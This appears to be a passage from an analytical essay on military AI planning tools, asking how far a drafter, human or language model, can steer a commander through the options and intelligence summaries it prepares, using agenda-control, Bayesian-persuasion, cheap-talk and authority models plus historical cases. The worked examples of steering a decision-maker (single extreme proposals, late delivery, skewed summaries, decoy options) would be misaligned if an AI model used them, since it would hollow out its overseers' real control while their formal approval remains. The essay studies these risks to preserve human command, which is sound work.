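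Gallitelli, an Italian Army major who examines COA-GPT at length, argues that human judgement is indispensable because numbers can't capture courage, the will to fight or the enemy's reactions. That is a good reason for a human to decide, but it doesn't show that the human will. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) also wants human decision-making to come first, but he thinks officers need planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection to counter automation bias, the habit of following a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. His proposal suggests that commanders need training to keep the decision in their own hands.

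### What officials have promised

American officials have repeatedly said that humans will stay in charge, usually in statements about firing weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran as head of US Central Command, promised in March 2026 that humans would always make the "final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. Other military leaders have also said that AI won't replace people as the final decision-makers on strikes, according to Task & Purpose. When the Pentagon announced Agent Network in June, its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the network would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". His statement doesn't cover recommending courses of action, which MeriTalk, the source of the quote, also lists among the network's purposes. The Pentagon's written policy has a similar limit, since the rule on human judgement in its 2023 directive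 concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The colonel's choice of where to place her battalions will affect who gets shot, but it is not a targeting decision. Some promises of human control are broad enough to include it. In Fox News' *Pentagon moving to ensure human control*, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said there must always be a human "making a final decision". The Department of War likewise says that commanders remain in charge of every decision Agent Network supports. Either promise would cover the colonel's approval of option A. But neither restricts who writes the options or decides which reports she hears about, so a headquarters could keep both promises while a model did those two jobs.

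Even for targeting, critics doubt that a final human approval is enough. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports Cooper's statement alongside the worry that the officers who review targets may rely too much on the system. According to Oliverio, critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 argued that having a person press an approval button doesn't by itself show control. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that the Iran campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and treats when a human exercises judgement as the central question of command.

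The optimists' case is easier to make for planning than for targeting, because there is usually more time. Bell's brigade had most of a day for each order, enough to argue over a plan and war-game it. But the Army Research Laboratory wants COA-GPT to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Commanders might spend the hours saved examining the options, or they might decide sooner, depending partly on how fast they thought the enemy was moving.

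## How far can whoever writes the options steer someone free to refuse them?

A commander can keep the right to refuse every plan and still choose from a list that somebody else has narrowed. The Royal Australian Air Force warns that AI can "quietly shrink command choice by filtering options before leaders decide", so that people approve outcomes they never really examined. Economists and political scientists have studied much the same problem for decades with voters, judges and company bosses, and four of their models help to calculate how much the choice shrinks in different circumstances. The military figures below are invented to show how steering works and what limits it, and they don't indicate how often it happens.

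In each model, one party, here called the drafter, prepares the options or the information, and another decides. The drafter could be a staff officer or a program. The models assume that the drafter has aims of its own. A language model may have none, but its training, its instructions or the documents people give it can still bias its drafts in one direction. In most of the calculations, a consistent bias has the same effect as an aim.

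### Take it or leave it

Suppose the colonel at the river wants 50 per cent of her brigade close to the bank. About 20 per cent is there already and will stay there if she approves no plan. The drafter wants as much of the brigade forward as possible and brings her a single proposal. Having no plan would leave her 30 points below what she wants, so she will accept anything up to 30 points above it. The drafter therefore proposes 80. She is free to refuse and judges the proposal correctly, yet she ends up no better off than with no plan at all. (At exactly 80 she has no reason to prefer either, so a careful drafter would propose 79.)

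Romer and Rosenthal (1978) built this model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* for local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only approve or reject it. The officials' power depends on the fallback, which is what happens if voters reject the proposal. In one example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, and if the old one is bad enough, they will approve a sum that every voter considers too high. In the colonel's case, a fallback of 10 would raise the limit to 90, and a fallback of 40 would lower it to 60.

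One odd result is that voters can be better off when officials may raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then leaves voters with a tolerable fallback, and officials have less power to push the proposal through. The military equivalent would be a decent standing plan that takes effect if the colonel approves nothing else. Delay gives the drafter more influence, because having no plan gets worse as the enemy gets closer. A drafter who delivers late can therefore get a more extreme plan approved than one who delivers early, even if the delay was an accident.

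Now suppose the colonel can order another option that would give her exactly 50, but the delay would be as bad for her as being 10 points off. She will refuse anything above 60. Romer and Rosenthal trace the officials' power to "barriers to entry" that keep out rival proposals, and the delay in getting a new option is one of those barriers. Optimists can fairly argue that a tool that writes plans in seconds almost removes it.

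But that calculation assumes the new plan would be at 50. If she asks the same drafter again, and all its plans lean forward, the new one might be at 75. Even if she lost only one point by asking, she would then accept anything up to 76. An independent planner would protect her better than a second attempt by the same drafter, even if she lost 10 points by using one.

Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote, no uncertainty, and officials who know what the voters want. Their voters also cannot amend the proposal, whereas the colonel can cross out 80 and write 50. If the rest of the plan still works after that change, the drafter has no power left. But it may not, because the staff worked out the routes, fuel and artillery for a brigade that was mostly forward. She will also see the same staff next week, and can stop trusting officers who keep bringing her extreme plans. The model supports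 the sceptics when a plan arrives late and is hard to change, and the optimists when she has time and can adjust the plan.

The 1978 paper does not test the theory. Romer and Rosenthal were preparing a test on Oregon's school districts, where the budget a district could spend without a vote grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to its 1916 spending. This fallback budget was zero in many districts, and Romer and Rosenthal expected those districts to approve larger budgets than similar districts with a higher fallback.

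### A summary designed to persuade

The colonel in that example knew exactly what the proposal contained and what would happen without it. But a drafter who also writes the intelligence summary can influence what she believes.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy's main effort will come in the north. The colonel will move her reserve there if she thinks the chance is at least 50 per cent, so without more information she leaves it where it is. The drafter wants the reserve in the north and fixes a rule for writing the summary. If the main effort will come in the north, the summary always reads "north". If it won't, the summary still reads "north" three times in seven.

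In 100 such operations, the enemy comes north 30 times, and the summary reads "north" each time. In the other 70, it reads "north" 30 times and "elsewhere" 40 times. The colonel therefore sees "north" 60 times, and it is right half the time. She knows the rule the summary follows, so when she sees "north" she works out that the odds are even and moves the reserve. She reasons correctly, yet she moves the reserve in 60 per cent of the operations, twice as often as the enemy comes north.

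*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and a perfectly rational judge who then decides whether to convict. The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent but convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

The summary doesn't make the colonel right more often. If she never moved the reserve, she would be right 70 times in 100. With the summary she is also right 70 times: 30 when she moves the reserve and the enemy comes, and 40 when she keeps it in place and the enemy doesn't. A fully honest summary would have made her right every time. The drafter has only replaced some cases of leaving the north weak with as many cases of sending the reserve there needlessly.

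Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating would let the drafter get a commander who reasons like this to move more than 60 per cent of the time. The limit falls if she demands stronger evidence, to 40 per cent if she needs to be 75 per cent sure. The drafter also has to know how sure she needs to be. If it designs the summary for a commander who moves at 50 per cent and she waits for 60, she never moves. Robertson reworks the courtroom example with a judge who feels losses more strongly than gains, and finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates that aversion to losses.

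Independent information helps her more. Each "north" from the summary leaves her exactly undecided, so even a little extra evidence can settle the matter. Suppose she also has a scout who is right 80 per cent of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the summary's. If she moves the reserve only when both point north, she moves it 30 times in 100 instead of 60, and her decision to move or hold is right 88 times in 100.

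A drafter who knew about the scout could redesign the rule. Under the best new rule for the drafter, worked out with Kamenica and Gentzkow's method, the colonel would move the reserve about 43 per cent of the time and be right 80 times in 100, the same as with the scout alone. A competing source therefore limits how far the drafter can steer her, but it doesn't make the drafter's summary any more useful to her.

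The model makes two demanding assumptions, that the drafter sticks to its rule after seeing the result and that the commander knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the first is reasonable where the law forces disclosure, as it does for American prosecutors with evidence that favours the accused, or where researchers must register a drug trial before it starts. The first assumption fits an intelligence section poorly, because an officer can rewrite the summary after reading the reports. Software with fixed instructions comes closer to meeting it, since it handles every day's reports in much the same way, though a language model's output can vary.

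The second assumption is harder to satisfy with a language model, because a commander is unlikely to know how often it wrongly writes "north". In a review of this research, Kamenica (2019) confines the theory to decision-makers who understand how their information is produced. The 60 per cent ceiling therefore applies only to a commander with that understanding. A drafter that always wrote "north" could make a colonel who simply believed the summary move the reserve every time.

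She also needs to have thought of the possibilities. One objection in *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion in which an economist connects the model to persuasive AI, is that listing all the possible states of the world is practically impossible in most cases. The colonel at the river had no probability in mind for a crossing at the bend because nobody had suggested one, so whoever left the tractor tracks out of the summary didn't have to persuade her of anything.

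### When the commander knows about the bias

Most drafters don't commit to a rule. They say what suits them at the time, and the commander has to guess how much to believe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation, which economists call cheap talk because sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff.

Suppose the right share of the artillery to put in the north could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with every figure equally likely. A staff officer knows the right figure but always wants 10 points more, and the colonel knows this. If she believed his exact figures, he would add 10. If she then subtracted 10, he would add 20, and so on. She can't rely on any exact figure he gives her.

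A rough answer can still be believable. Suppose he says "a little" when the right figure is below 30 and "a lot" when it is above. The colonel responds by choosing the middle of the range, 15 or 65. When the right figure is exactly 30, he would like 40, which is 25 points from both. Below 30 he prefers 15, and above 30 he prefers 65, so he has no reason to mislead her.

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), a set of MIT teaching slides, gives the general condition for where such a dividing line can fall. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a bias of b and two messages, the line c must lie where the officer's preferred figure, c + b, is halfway between the colonel's two responses, c/2 and (1 + c)/2, so c = 1/2 − 2b. The line is at 0.3 when the bias is 0.1, and at 0.1 when the bias is 0.2. When the bias is 0.25, the line reaches zero, which leaves no room for the lower message. At that bias or above, the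 colonel cannot believe anything the officer says, so he ignores him and chooses 50 per cent.

Sobel and Crawford prove that honest communication in their model always divides the scale into ranges. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem is right.

This supports the optimists. In the example with a 10-point bias, the colonel puts 15 per cent in the north three times in ten and 65 per cent the other seven. That averages 50, the same as if she had no adviser, so the officer's bias hasn't moved her on average. But she has lost a lot of information. Her typical error (the root mean square) is about 18 points, compared with 29 if she hears nothing. She would do better to let the officer decide, despite his bias, because the error would then be 10 points.

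Deimen and Szalay (2017) give a reason not to delegate decisions to an expert. In their model, the expert also chooses what to find out. He learns what serves his own aims if he will make the decision himself, but if he has to convince the decision-maker, he may have to learn things that are useful to both of them. In some settings, the decision-maker then does better by taking advice than by delegating.

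**A bias nobody suspects** can steer the colonel. If she thinks the officer is honest, she takes his figures at face value, and a bias of 25 points shifts her decision by the full 25 points until she runs out of artillery to send. If she had known about the bias, she would have ignored him and it would have had no effect. Yet her decisions are slightly better when she trusts him, because she is off by at most 25 points, compared with typically 29 when she ignores him. Suspicion therefore prevents him from steering her, but she then needs another source to replace his information.

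A second adviser can keep the first honest. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which the decision-maker asks two advisers the same question. If they agree, she acts on the answer, and if they disagree, she does something both would hate, so neither gains by lying alone. Wolitzky notes that an action both would hate may not exist in practice. The arrangement would also work poorly with two copies of the same language model, which could agree because they share a mistake.

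A language model doesn't have to behave like Sobel and Crawford's adviser, the officer who exaggerates more when he expects the colonel to discount what he says. If the model's bias is steady and tests show that its figures run 10 points high, she can subtract 10 and recover the right answer, which she could never do with the officer. A measured bias may therefore do little harm, but she can't correct for one that nobody has noticed. In the classroom war game at the Command and General Staff College, however, the bias wasn't steady. The model favoured the friendly side more when officers described that side in greater detail, so a single correction wouldn't have fixed it.

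### Formal and real authority

A busy commander may not have enough time to judge advice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model how someone can have formal authority, the right to decide, without real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control a company's directors, but top executives may dominate the board and in turn approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

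Suppose the commander learns enough to judge the possible plans herself with probability E, and the drafter learns enough with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the plan she likes best, whatever the drafter recommends. If only the drafter is informed, she approves its recommendation, because a plan chosen blindly could be a disaster. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. The drafter's choice therefore stands in (1 − E)e of cases. With e at 0.9, the results are:

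| Chance that the commander is informed (E) | She makes her own choice | The drafter's choice stands | Neither knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 72% | 8% |

The commander's legal position is the same in both rows. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority In Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. That supports the optimists on who has the right to decide, but the commander in the second row uses that right to make her own choice only one time in five.

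The 72 per cent isn't a rate of bad decisions, because the drafter and the commander may prefer the same plan. If they do 70 per cent of the time, the commander gets a plan she wouldn't have picked in about 22 per cent of all cases when E is 0.2, and in about 5 per cent when E is 0.8. A staff that shares her aims can have a great deal of real authority without doing much damage, as could a program that reliably followed her intent.

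In Aghion and Tirole's model, both sides also choose how much effort to put into investigating. The better the drafter, the less the commander gains by investigating for herself. If the commander and drafter prefer the same plan 70 per cent of the time, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the value of her own investigation by about 43 per cent. A sensible commander would then spend less time on it, so E would fall as e rose, and the drafter would gain real authority from both changes. This favours the sceptics, and it doesn't depend on the commander being lazy or too impressed by the machine.

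Some of the model's other results count against human staffs. The more a boss intervenes, the less effort a subordinate puts into ideas that she may overrule. A subordinate who knows a lot may also hide information that would help her investigate, because he fears she will choose something he dislikes. With e at 0.9, he shares it only if her favourite plan would give him, on average, more than 90 per cent of what his own would. A program has no career to protect and doesn't get discouraged, so a commander could question it as often as she likes without causing these problems. The officers who run it might still have reasons to hide information from her.

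A commander who knows little can sometimes keep some control. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the serious options would hurt the boss and the subordinate can prove which one it is. The boss can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules that option out. The colonel could likewise refuse to sign until the supply section shows that the guns won't run out of ammunition. But this works only if she knows about the danger and can verify the answer.

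Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates more real authority, and a brigade in the field faces a lot of both. No colonel could have read all the spot reports that reached the brigade at Fort Polk, so E was close to zero for most of what they contained, whether people or software sorted them. AI could still raise E for the plan if it gave the colonel more time to study it, as Colonel Bell says it gave his staff more time to war-game. If she used that time to approve more plans instead, E would fall.

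### Decoy options

All four models assume a commander who reasons well, but the list of options might also influence her through an ordinary quirk of judgement. Suppose plan A holds the river for 72 hours and loses 20 per cent of the brigade, while plan B holds it for 60 hours and loses 12 per cent. The choice between them is hard. The drafter then adds plan C, which holds the river for 66 hours and loses 22 per cent. Plan C is worse than A in both respects, so nobody should choose it, and it shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. But it may make A look better, because it is clearly worse than A and not clearly worse than B.

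Psychologists call this the decoy effect, or attraction effect. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported it in 1982 in experiments on consumer choices. A drafter could use the throwaway options that staffs sometimes write to fill out a list in this way, but a throwaway works as a decoy only if it is similar to the favoured plan and visibly worse.

Researchers disagree about how often the effect appears outside simplified experiments. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it was mostly limited to products described entirely in numbers. It typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on conditions that failed replications often lacked, such as people noticing that the decoy is worse and not already having a strong preference.

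Both sides' findings suggest that the format of the briefing matters. The decoy effect was strongest in experiments that resemble a decision matrix scoring every plan in numbers, and it faded in cases more like a sketch map or a commander who has already walked the ground. But these experiments tested shoppers' choices, so they are weak evidence of how colonels choose and give the sceptics little support. The sceptics' case doesn't depend on the decoy effect, because the drafter in the first model got 80 per cent of the brigade forward by offering a single option.

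### What decides how far the steering goes

How far a drafter can steer a commander depends on how hard it is to get a fresh option, how much independent information she has, how suspicious she is of the drafter, and how busy she is. At the river, all four made the colonel easier to steer, although nobody was trying to steer her. A fresh option would have left the staff short of time, she hadn't spoken to the patrol, she trusted her intelligence officer, and she had left the annexes to her staff.

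AI clearly improves only one of these, how easily the commander can get another option. Independent information probably matters most, because the others depend on it. Without it, a new option is likely to repeat the old one's faults, a suspicious commander has nothing else to believe, and extra time only lets her study the drafter's account more closely.

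## Have human staffs steered their commanders?

Human staffs have often narrowed their commanders' options, usually out of habit or for lack of time. Researchers have watched them do it in exercises, and historians have reconstructed a few decisions almost hour by hour. It is harder to show that the narrowing changed what a commander decided, because nobody can rerun the same decision with a fuller list of options.

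### One option, sometimes two

*Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) reviews studies of how headquarters plan, mostly at division level, going back to 1973. They include years of work by the US Army Research Institute, the Army's centre for behavioural science. Doctrine already told staffs to produce several distinct courses of action, but when Castro and colleagues followed a division through seven planning cycles, its staff considered only one in three cycles and two in the other four. Nine of the 23 courses of action the researchers examined were incomplete, most often because they left out how the enemy would react or whether the plan would accomplish the mission.

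A second option wasn't always a real alternative. Powell and Schmidt asked two colonels at the Army War College to plan in the roles of a corps commander and his operations officer. The colonels' second plan was a revision of their first, and they knew this went against their instructions. In other research that Fallesen cites, Michel and Riedel found that in every case officers chose the first option they had developed. Geva studied decisions in the 1973 Yom Kippur War and found that commanders had more than one option but adopted whichever came up first.

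If the first idea is usually chosen, whoever proposes it may have more influence than whoever approves it. At the river, the proposer would be the planner who first suggested holding both bridges, unless the colonel had suggested something herself.

An entirely human headquarters can evidently skip the formal approval too. Metlay and colleagues videotaped five battalion command groups on the first and last days of an exercise. No staff formally presented a plan for approval in any of the ten sessions, and in four of them the commander took very little part in the planning. However, the commanders may have agreed to the plans in conversation, and an observer at another exercise saw a commander do nearly all the planning himself.

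Information also gets lost inside a staff. Kaplan had experts pick out the critical facts in a battalion exercise and tested the staff on them afterwards. At least one person had handled each fact, but the battalion as a whole remembered only 81 per cent of them. People remembered 63 per cent of what they had received from others on the staff, and the six worst pairs of officers passed on between 17 and 37 per cent.

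A commander can't always recover missing information by asking questions. During one exercise, a briefer told the commander that a corps would run out of tank ammunition in a day and a half, then moved on to the next subject. The commander stopped him and asked which units would run out, where they were and what he could do about it. Nobody knew. The commander had asked the kind of questions optimists hope a commander will ask, but his staff had reported a number without working out what it meant.

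Real analysts have also behaved like the intelligence officer who dismissed the tractor tracks. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave military analysts a situation, asked them to predict where the enemy would come from, and then gave them more information. The analysts mostly grew more confident in their first prediction. They recognised contrary evidence but gave it less weight, and sometimes took it for enemy deception.

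These studies are small and more than thirty years old, and Fallesen deliberately organized his review around failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often a staff today offers only one option or loses a fact. But they show that omissions like the one at the river can happen without bad intent or software.

### Choosing first and scoring afterwards

An experiment at Fort Leavenworth, reported in *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support Upon Selecting a Tactical Course of Action* (Fallesen, Carter and colleagues, 1992), examined how officers choose between plans. The researchers paired up 28 infantry, armour and artillery officers, all majors or above. Each pair received the same two courses of action for a division's attack, and had to pick one and justify the choice. Four pairs worked however they liked, five followed nine set steps on worksheets, and five followed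 the same steps with a computer. The researchers measured, among other things, the facts each pair identified, the results of its war game, when it decided and how well it justified its choice. A panel of experts had spent months preparing a solution for comparison.

The pairs who followed the steps justified their choices better. But 13 of the 14 pairs reached a conclusion earlier than the official method called for. Concluding early did less harm than the manuals suggested, since five pairs later changed their minds, four of them to the option the experts preferred.

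The scoring is more troubling. The ten pairs who followed the steps rated both options on objective and subjective factors, weighted the ratings and added them up. The two options scored almost equally on the objective factors. The researchers thought that the pairs then "seemed to load the subjective factors" to make the totals match the choice they had already made. If the staff at the river had already settled on plan A, they could likewise have chosen weights to support it without feeling dishonest. The colonel would then have learned from the totals only what her staff preferred.

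The pairs also failed to identify 78 per cent of the facts that experts considered relevant, and those who overlooked the enemy's second wave of forces and its bridging equipment were the ones who chose the wrong option. This is the closest the research comes to linking an omission with a different decision, but the evidence is weak because there were only 14 pairs. No commander took part, so the experiment shows how drafters make mistakes, not how far a commander follows them. The computers eliminated the arithmetic errors that every pair on worksheets had made, but the justifications were no better.

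### Commanders who settle early

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire officers make decisions, thinks the official method misdescribes how experts decide. In his account, an experienced commander recognises the situation as a familiar kind, and a workable response comes to mind. She imagines carrying it out, then adopts it if it would work, adjusts it if it would nearly work, and looks for another only if it would fail. Thordsen and colleagues analysed 27 decisions in a battalion's planning of obstacles, and 26 followed this pattern.

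Schmitt and Klein, in *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999), turn that account into a way of running a headquarters. The commander proposes a plan at the start, perhaps with a few trusted advisers, and the staff tests it, works out the details and war-games it against several possible enemy actions. They cite an earlier study in which a commander produced better options than his staff in a fraction of the time. Colonel Bell and two of his officers did something similar at Fort Polk, where they built the courses of action by hand.

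Klein's work supports both sides of the argument about steering. A commander who arrives with her own plan can ignore the staff's list, and then it hardly matters who wrote it. But the same habit of taking the first workable plan could lead her to accept a draft that reaches her before she has an idea of her own. Software that delivers a complete plan in seconds will often do so before she has thought of one. Schmitt and Klein never saw a war game eliminate a plan. They think analysis had already removed the bad ones, but it may also be hard to give up a plan once everyone has started working on it.

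Settling on a plan early can work well. Lussier found that groups who quickly picked a candidate solution and then worked on it did much better than groups who compared options side by side, although his test was a resource-allocation puzzle rather than a battle. But an early choice needs a good grasp of the situation. The colonel could have instantly recognised a familiar river defence and still left the bend empty, because the summary she relied on left out the tracks.

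The Army has accepted much of this criticism. Ike (2014) found in *Bridging the Chasm* that by 2012 its planning doctrine had incorporated intuitive models like Klein's and a faster technique for making decisions once fighting starts. But he found so little research on whether commanders and staffs understood the process that he had to interview instructors, observers and staff officers.

### Throwaway options

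When doctrine or a commander asks for three options and the staff believes in only one, a well-known solution is to add two that it doesn't believe in. Fallesen reports that officers sometimes call the three the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away". A commander with that list has one plan and a variation on it, which is close to the single take-it-or-leave-it proposal in Romer and Rosenthal's model, except that she may believe she has compared three plans.

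Chersicla (2023), in *A Lesson from History*, gives three reasons why planners do this. They may want to push the commander towards the plan they prefer. They may believe they already know what the commander wants and see no point in developing anything else. Or they may have run out of time. Only the first is an attempt to steer the commander. In the second case the commander has steered the staff, perhaps without meaning to, and the advice she receives is based on her own opinion.

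Chersicla, a US Army strategist, advises against throwaway options because somebody might choose one. His example is Nicias, an Athenian general who opposed the invasion of Sicily in 415 BC. Nicias told the citizens that they would need an enormous fleet and army, expecting the cost to put them off. They decided that such a large force would make the expedition safe and voted for it. Athens lost the campaign, and Nicias, one of its commanders, died in it. He had inflated the requirements of an existing plan rather than adding a throwaway option, but he too risked having his proposal accepted.

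Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often commanders reject the option their staff recommends. The nearest evidence, from a few exercises and one war, is that first options usually win. A rejection rate would be hard to interpret. If colonels approved 95 per cent of recommendations, their staffs might be steering them, or might know them well enough to bring plans they would like. A count of rejections would also miss changes a commander makes before the options are compared, as when the colonel at the river moved the demolition of a bridge from one option to another.

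### Advisers to presidents

National leaders and their advisers leave better records than brigades do. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), the political scientist Richard Betts compared the advice that generals and civilians gave American presidents. The generals weren't consistently more eager than the civilians to go to war, and their advice had the most influence when they opposed using force. When a general wants to fight, a president can overrule him by doing less than he asks, but it is harder to send forces into a war that their own chiefs have said they can't win.

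In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) coded how aggressive officials' recommendations were, as Betts had, and also used a computer to analyse 5,404 statements and memos from Cold War crises. He found that the State Department and the civilians at the Pentagon were about equally likely to favour the more aggressive response, but they supplied different information. Diplomats said more about an adversary's politics and expressed more uncertainty, while defence officials said more about its forces, which are easier to count. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, the State Department's advice scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is the most political, and the military departments' advice averaged 0.35.

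A leader who hears mainly from one department can therefore get a one-sided view even if nobody argues for a policy. Schub thinks this helps explain why President Bush was surprised by how Iraqis received American troops in 2003. But Bush was partly responsible, because his own process had restricted advice from the people best placed to judge Iraqi politics.

Advisers' personal views matter as well. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used the backgrounds of 1,134 participants to estimate how readily each would favour force. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th. When hawks dominated a meeting, the president was more likely to decide on a threat, a military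 move or some other hostile step.

This is the best statistical evidence that advisers change decisions, but it isn't proof. Presidents choose their advisers, and a president who already wants to act tough may invite the hawks. Jost and colleagues partly address this by comparing meetings under the same president, but they can't assign advisers at random. Their records also suggest that presidents don't passively accept what they hear. In a sample of the meetings, presidents asked for information or advice in about a third of their contributions, and 64 per cent of the sampled meetings included some disagreement.

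Advisers can gain influence without making decisions worse. *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis* uses data on countries around the world from 1946 to 2015 and finds that leaders who bring officials into their decisions tend to do better in crises. A leader who shuts out advisers to avoid being steered may end up less informed, like the colonel who ignores her biased artillery adviser in the cheap-talk model.

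### Moltke and the Kaiser, 1 August 1914

Kaiser Wilhelm II had just ordered the German army to mobilise when his ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral too, if Germany didn't attack France. The Kaiser, who commanded the army in war under the constitution, wanted to send all of it east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him this was impossible. By Moltke's own account, published after his death, he said that preparing to deploy a million men took a year, and that a sudden change would produce an armed mob without supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, who had planned the victory over France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

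The Kaiser got part of what he wanted. He halted the advance into Luxembourg, though Moltke refused to sign the order. The two men agreed that the western deployment would go ahead and that troops could move east afterwards. Late that evening a telegram from King George V made clear that the British offer was a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked.

Moltke's staff had shaped this choice long before that afternoon. It had kept a separate plan for deploying mainly in the east but stopped updating it in 1913. The Kaiser was free to refuse the western plan, but Moltke claimed that the alternative by then was chaos. Barbara Tuchman, in *The Guns of August* (1962), describes how General von Staab, who ran the army's railway section, was so stung by this claim that he wrote a book to refute it. Staab calculated that he could have had four of the seven armies in the east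 by 15 August.

A different answer from Moltke would probably not have kept Germany out of war with France. The British offer lasted only a few hours, and France, Russia's ally, ordered its own mobilisation the same day. Historians dispute what the British foreign secretary meant and whether Staab's timetable would have worked in practice. They also disagree about how much the plans mattered. A. J. P. Taylor blamed rigid railway timetables for the war, while Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had aims that made them willing to risk it. On Fischer's view, Moltke was steering the Kaiser within a policy that Germany's leaders had largely accepted.

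### Hentsch on the Marne, September 1914

Five weeks later, Moltke was in Luxembourg with little idea of what his armies near Paris were doing. A gap of about 40 kilometres or more had opened between the First Army, under Alexander von Kluck, and the Second, under Karl von Bülow, and British and French troops were moving into it. On 8 September, Moltke sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, his head of intelligence, to visit five army headquarters by car, but gave him no written orders.

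Hentsch spent that night with the Second Army, where Bülow was already gloomy and decided the next morning to retreat. Hentsch drove on to the First Army and spoke to its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, without seeing Kluck. Kuhl protested that his army was beating the French in front of it. Hentsch told him that the Second Army was a wreck and was falling back, claimed to have full powers from Moltke, and ordered a retreat. Kuhl gave way, Kluck accepted the retreat, and the German advance on Paris ended.

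Kluck commanded the army and Moltke could give him orders, while Hentsch commanded nobody. Hentsch either steered Kluck or used authority that Moltke had delegated to him, depending on what Moltke told him in a conversation that nobody wrote down. Hentsch maintained that Moltke had authorized him to order a retreat if he thought it necessary. Other officers remembered a narrower instruction, to coordinate the armies if a retreat had already begun. An official inquiry cleared Hentsch in 1917.

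Even if Hentsch had no right to give the order, he was the only person in the room who had seen the Second Army. Kuhl could argue about his own front but had no quick way to check what Hentsch said about Bülow's, which gave Hentsch influence whatever his instructions were.

Kuhl later wrote that the army had given up a victory it could have won. The opposing argument is that Bülow's retreat had left the First Army exposed, so Kluck would have had to follow or risk the enemy getting behind him. This seems more likely, though Kluck might have held on for another day and done more damage first. If so, Hentsch's influence on the retreat depends partly on his visit to Bülow's headquarters the night before, which Holger Herwig reconstructs in *The Marne, 1914* (2009). Historians still disagree about whether Hentsch persuaded Bülow to retreat or found him ready to do so.

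### The option to kill Soleimani, January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's operations abroad, near Baghdad airport. President Trump made the decision. The next day the *New York Times* reported that senior military officials had included the killing as the most extreme option on a list of responses to attacks in Iraq, and had not expected him to choose it. The newspaper also reported that Pentagon officials had often given presidents improbable options since 2001 to make the others look more acceptable.

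If that is right, the tactic worked at first. On 28 December Trump rejected the killing and approved air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia instead. Then supporters of the militia attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and he chose the killing after all, an option his officials could not withdraw once he had seen it.

One reason to doubt the story is that it came from unnamed officials, who had a motive to distance themselves from a decision that many people thought reckless. Another is that NBC News reported that Trump had approved the killing seven months before it happened, on the condition that Iran caused an American's death. If so, he hardly needed a list to give him the idea, and his officials should have known he might choose it.

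If Trump hadn't been given the option of killing Soleimani, he might have ordered more strikes on militias, or he might have asked for that option himself. Iran responded to the killing with missiles that left more than 100 American troops with brain injuries, and its air defences mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. More strikes on militias probably wouldn't have had those consequences. People still dispute whether Soleimani was planning an imminent attack, as the administration claimed.

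### Eisenhower and the airborne drops, 1944

A week before D-Day, Air Chief Marshal Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory asked General Eisenhower to cancel the drop of two American airborne divisions behind Utah Beach because German reinforcements had moved into the area. Eisenhower recalled in his memoir, *Crusade in Europe* (1948), that Leigh-Mallory expected to lose half of the parachute troops and 70 per cent of the gliders, and called the drop a futile slaughter.

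Leigh-Mallory commanded the air forces for the invasion under Eisenhower, the supreme commander, so this was expert advice from the man responsible for getting the troops there. Eisenhower told Leigh-Mallory to put the advice in writing, so that the record would protect him if he turned out to be right, and went to his tent to think. General Bradley, who commanded the American landings, had already told Eisenhower that the troops coming ashore at Utah needed the paratroopers to secure the routes off the beach, so cancelling the drop would mean cancelling the Utah landing. Eisenhower ordered the drop to go ahead.

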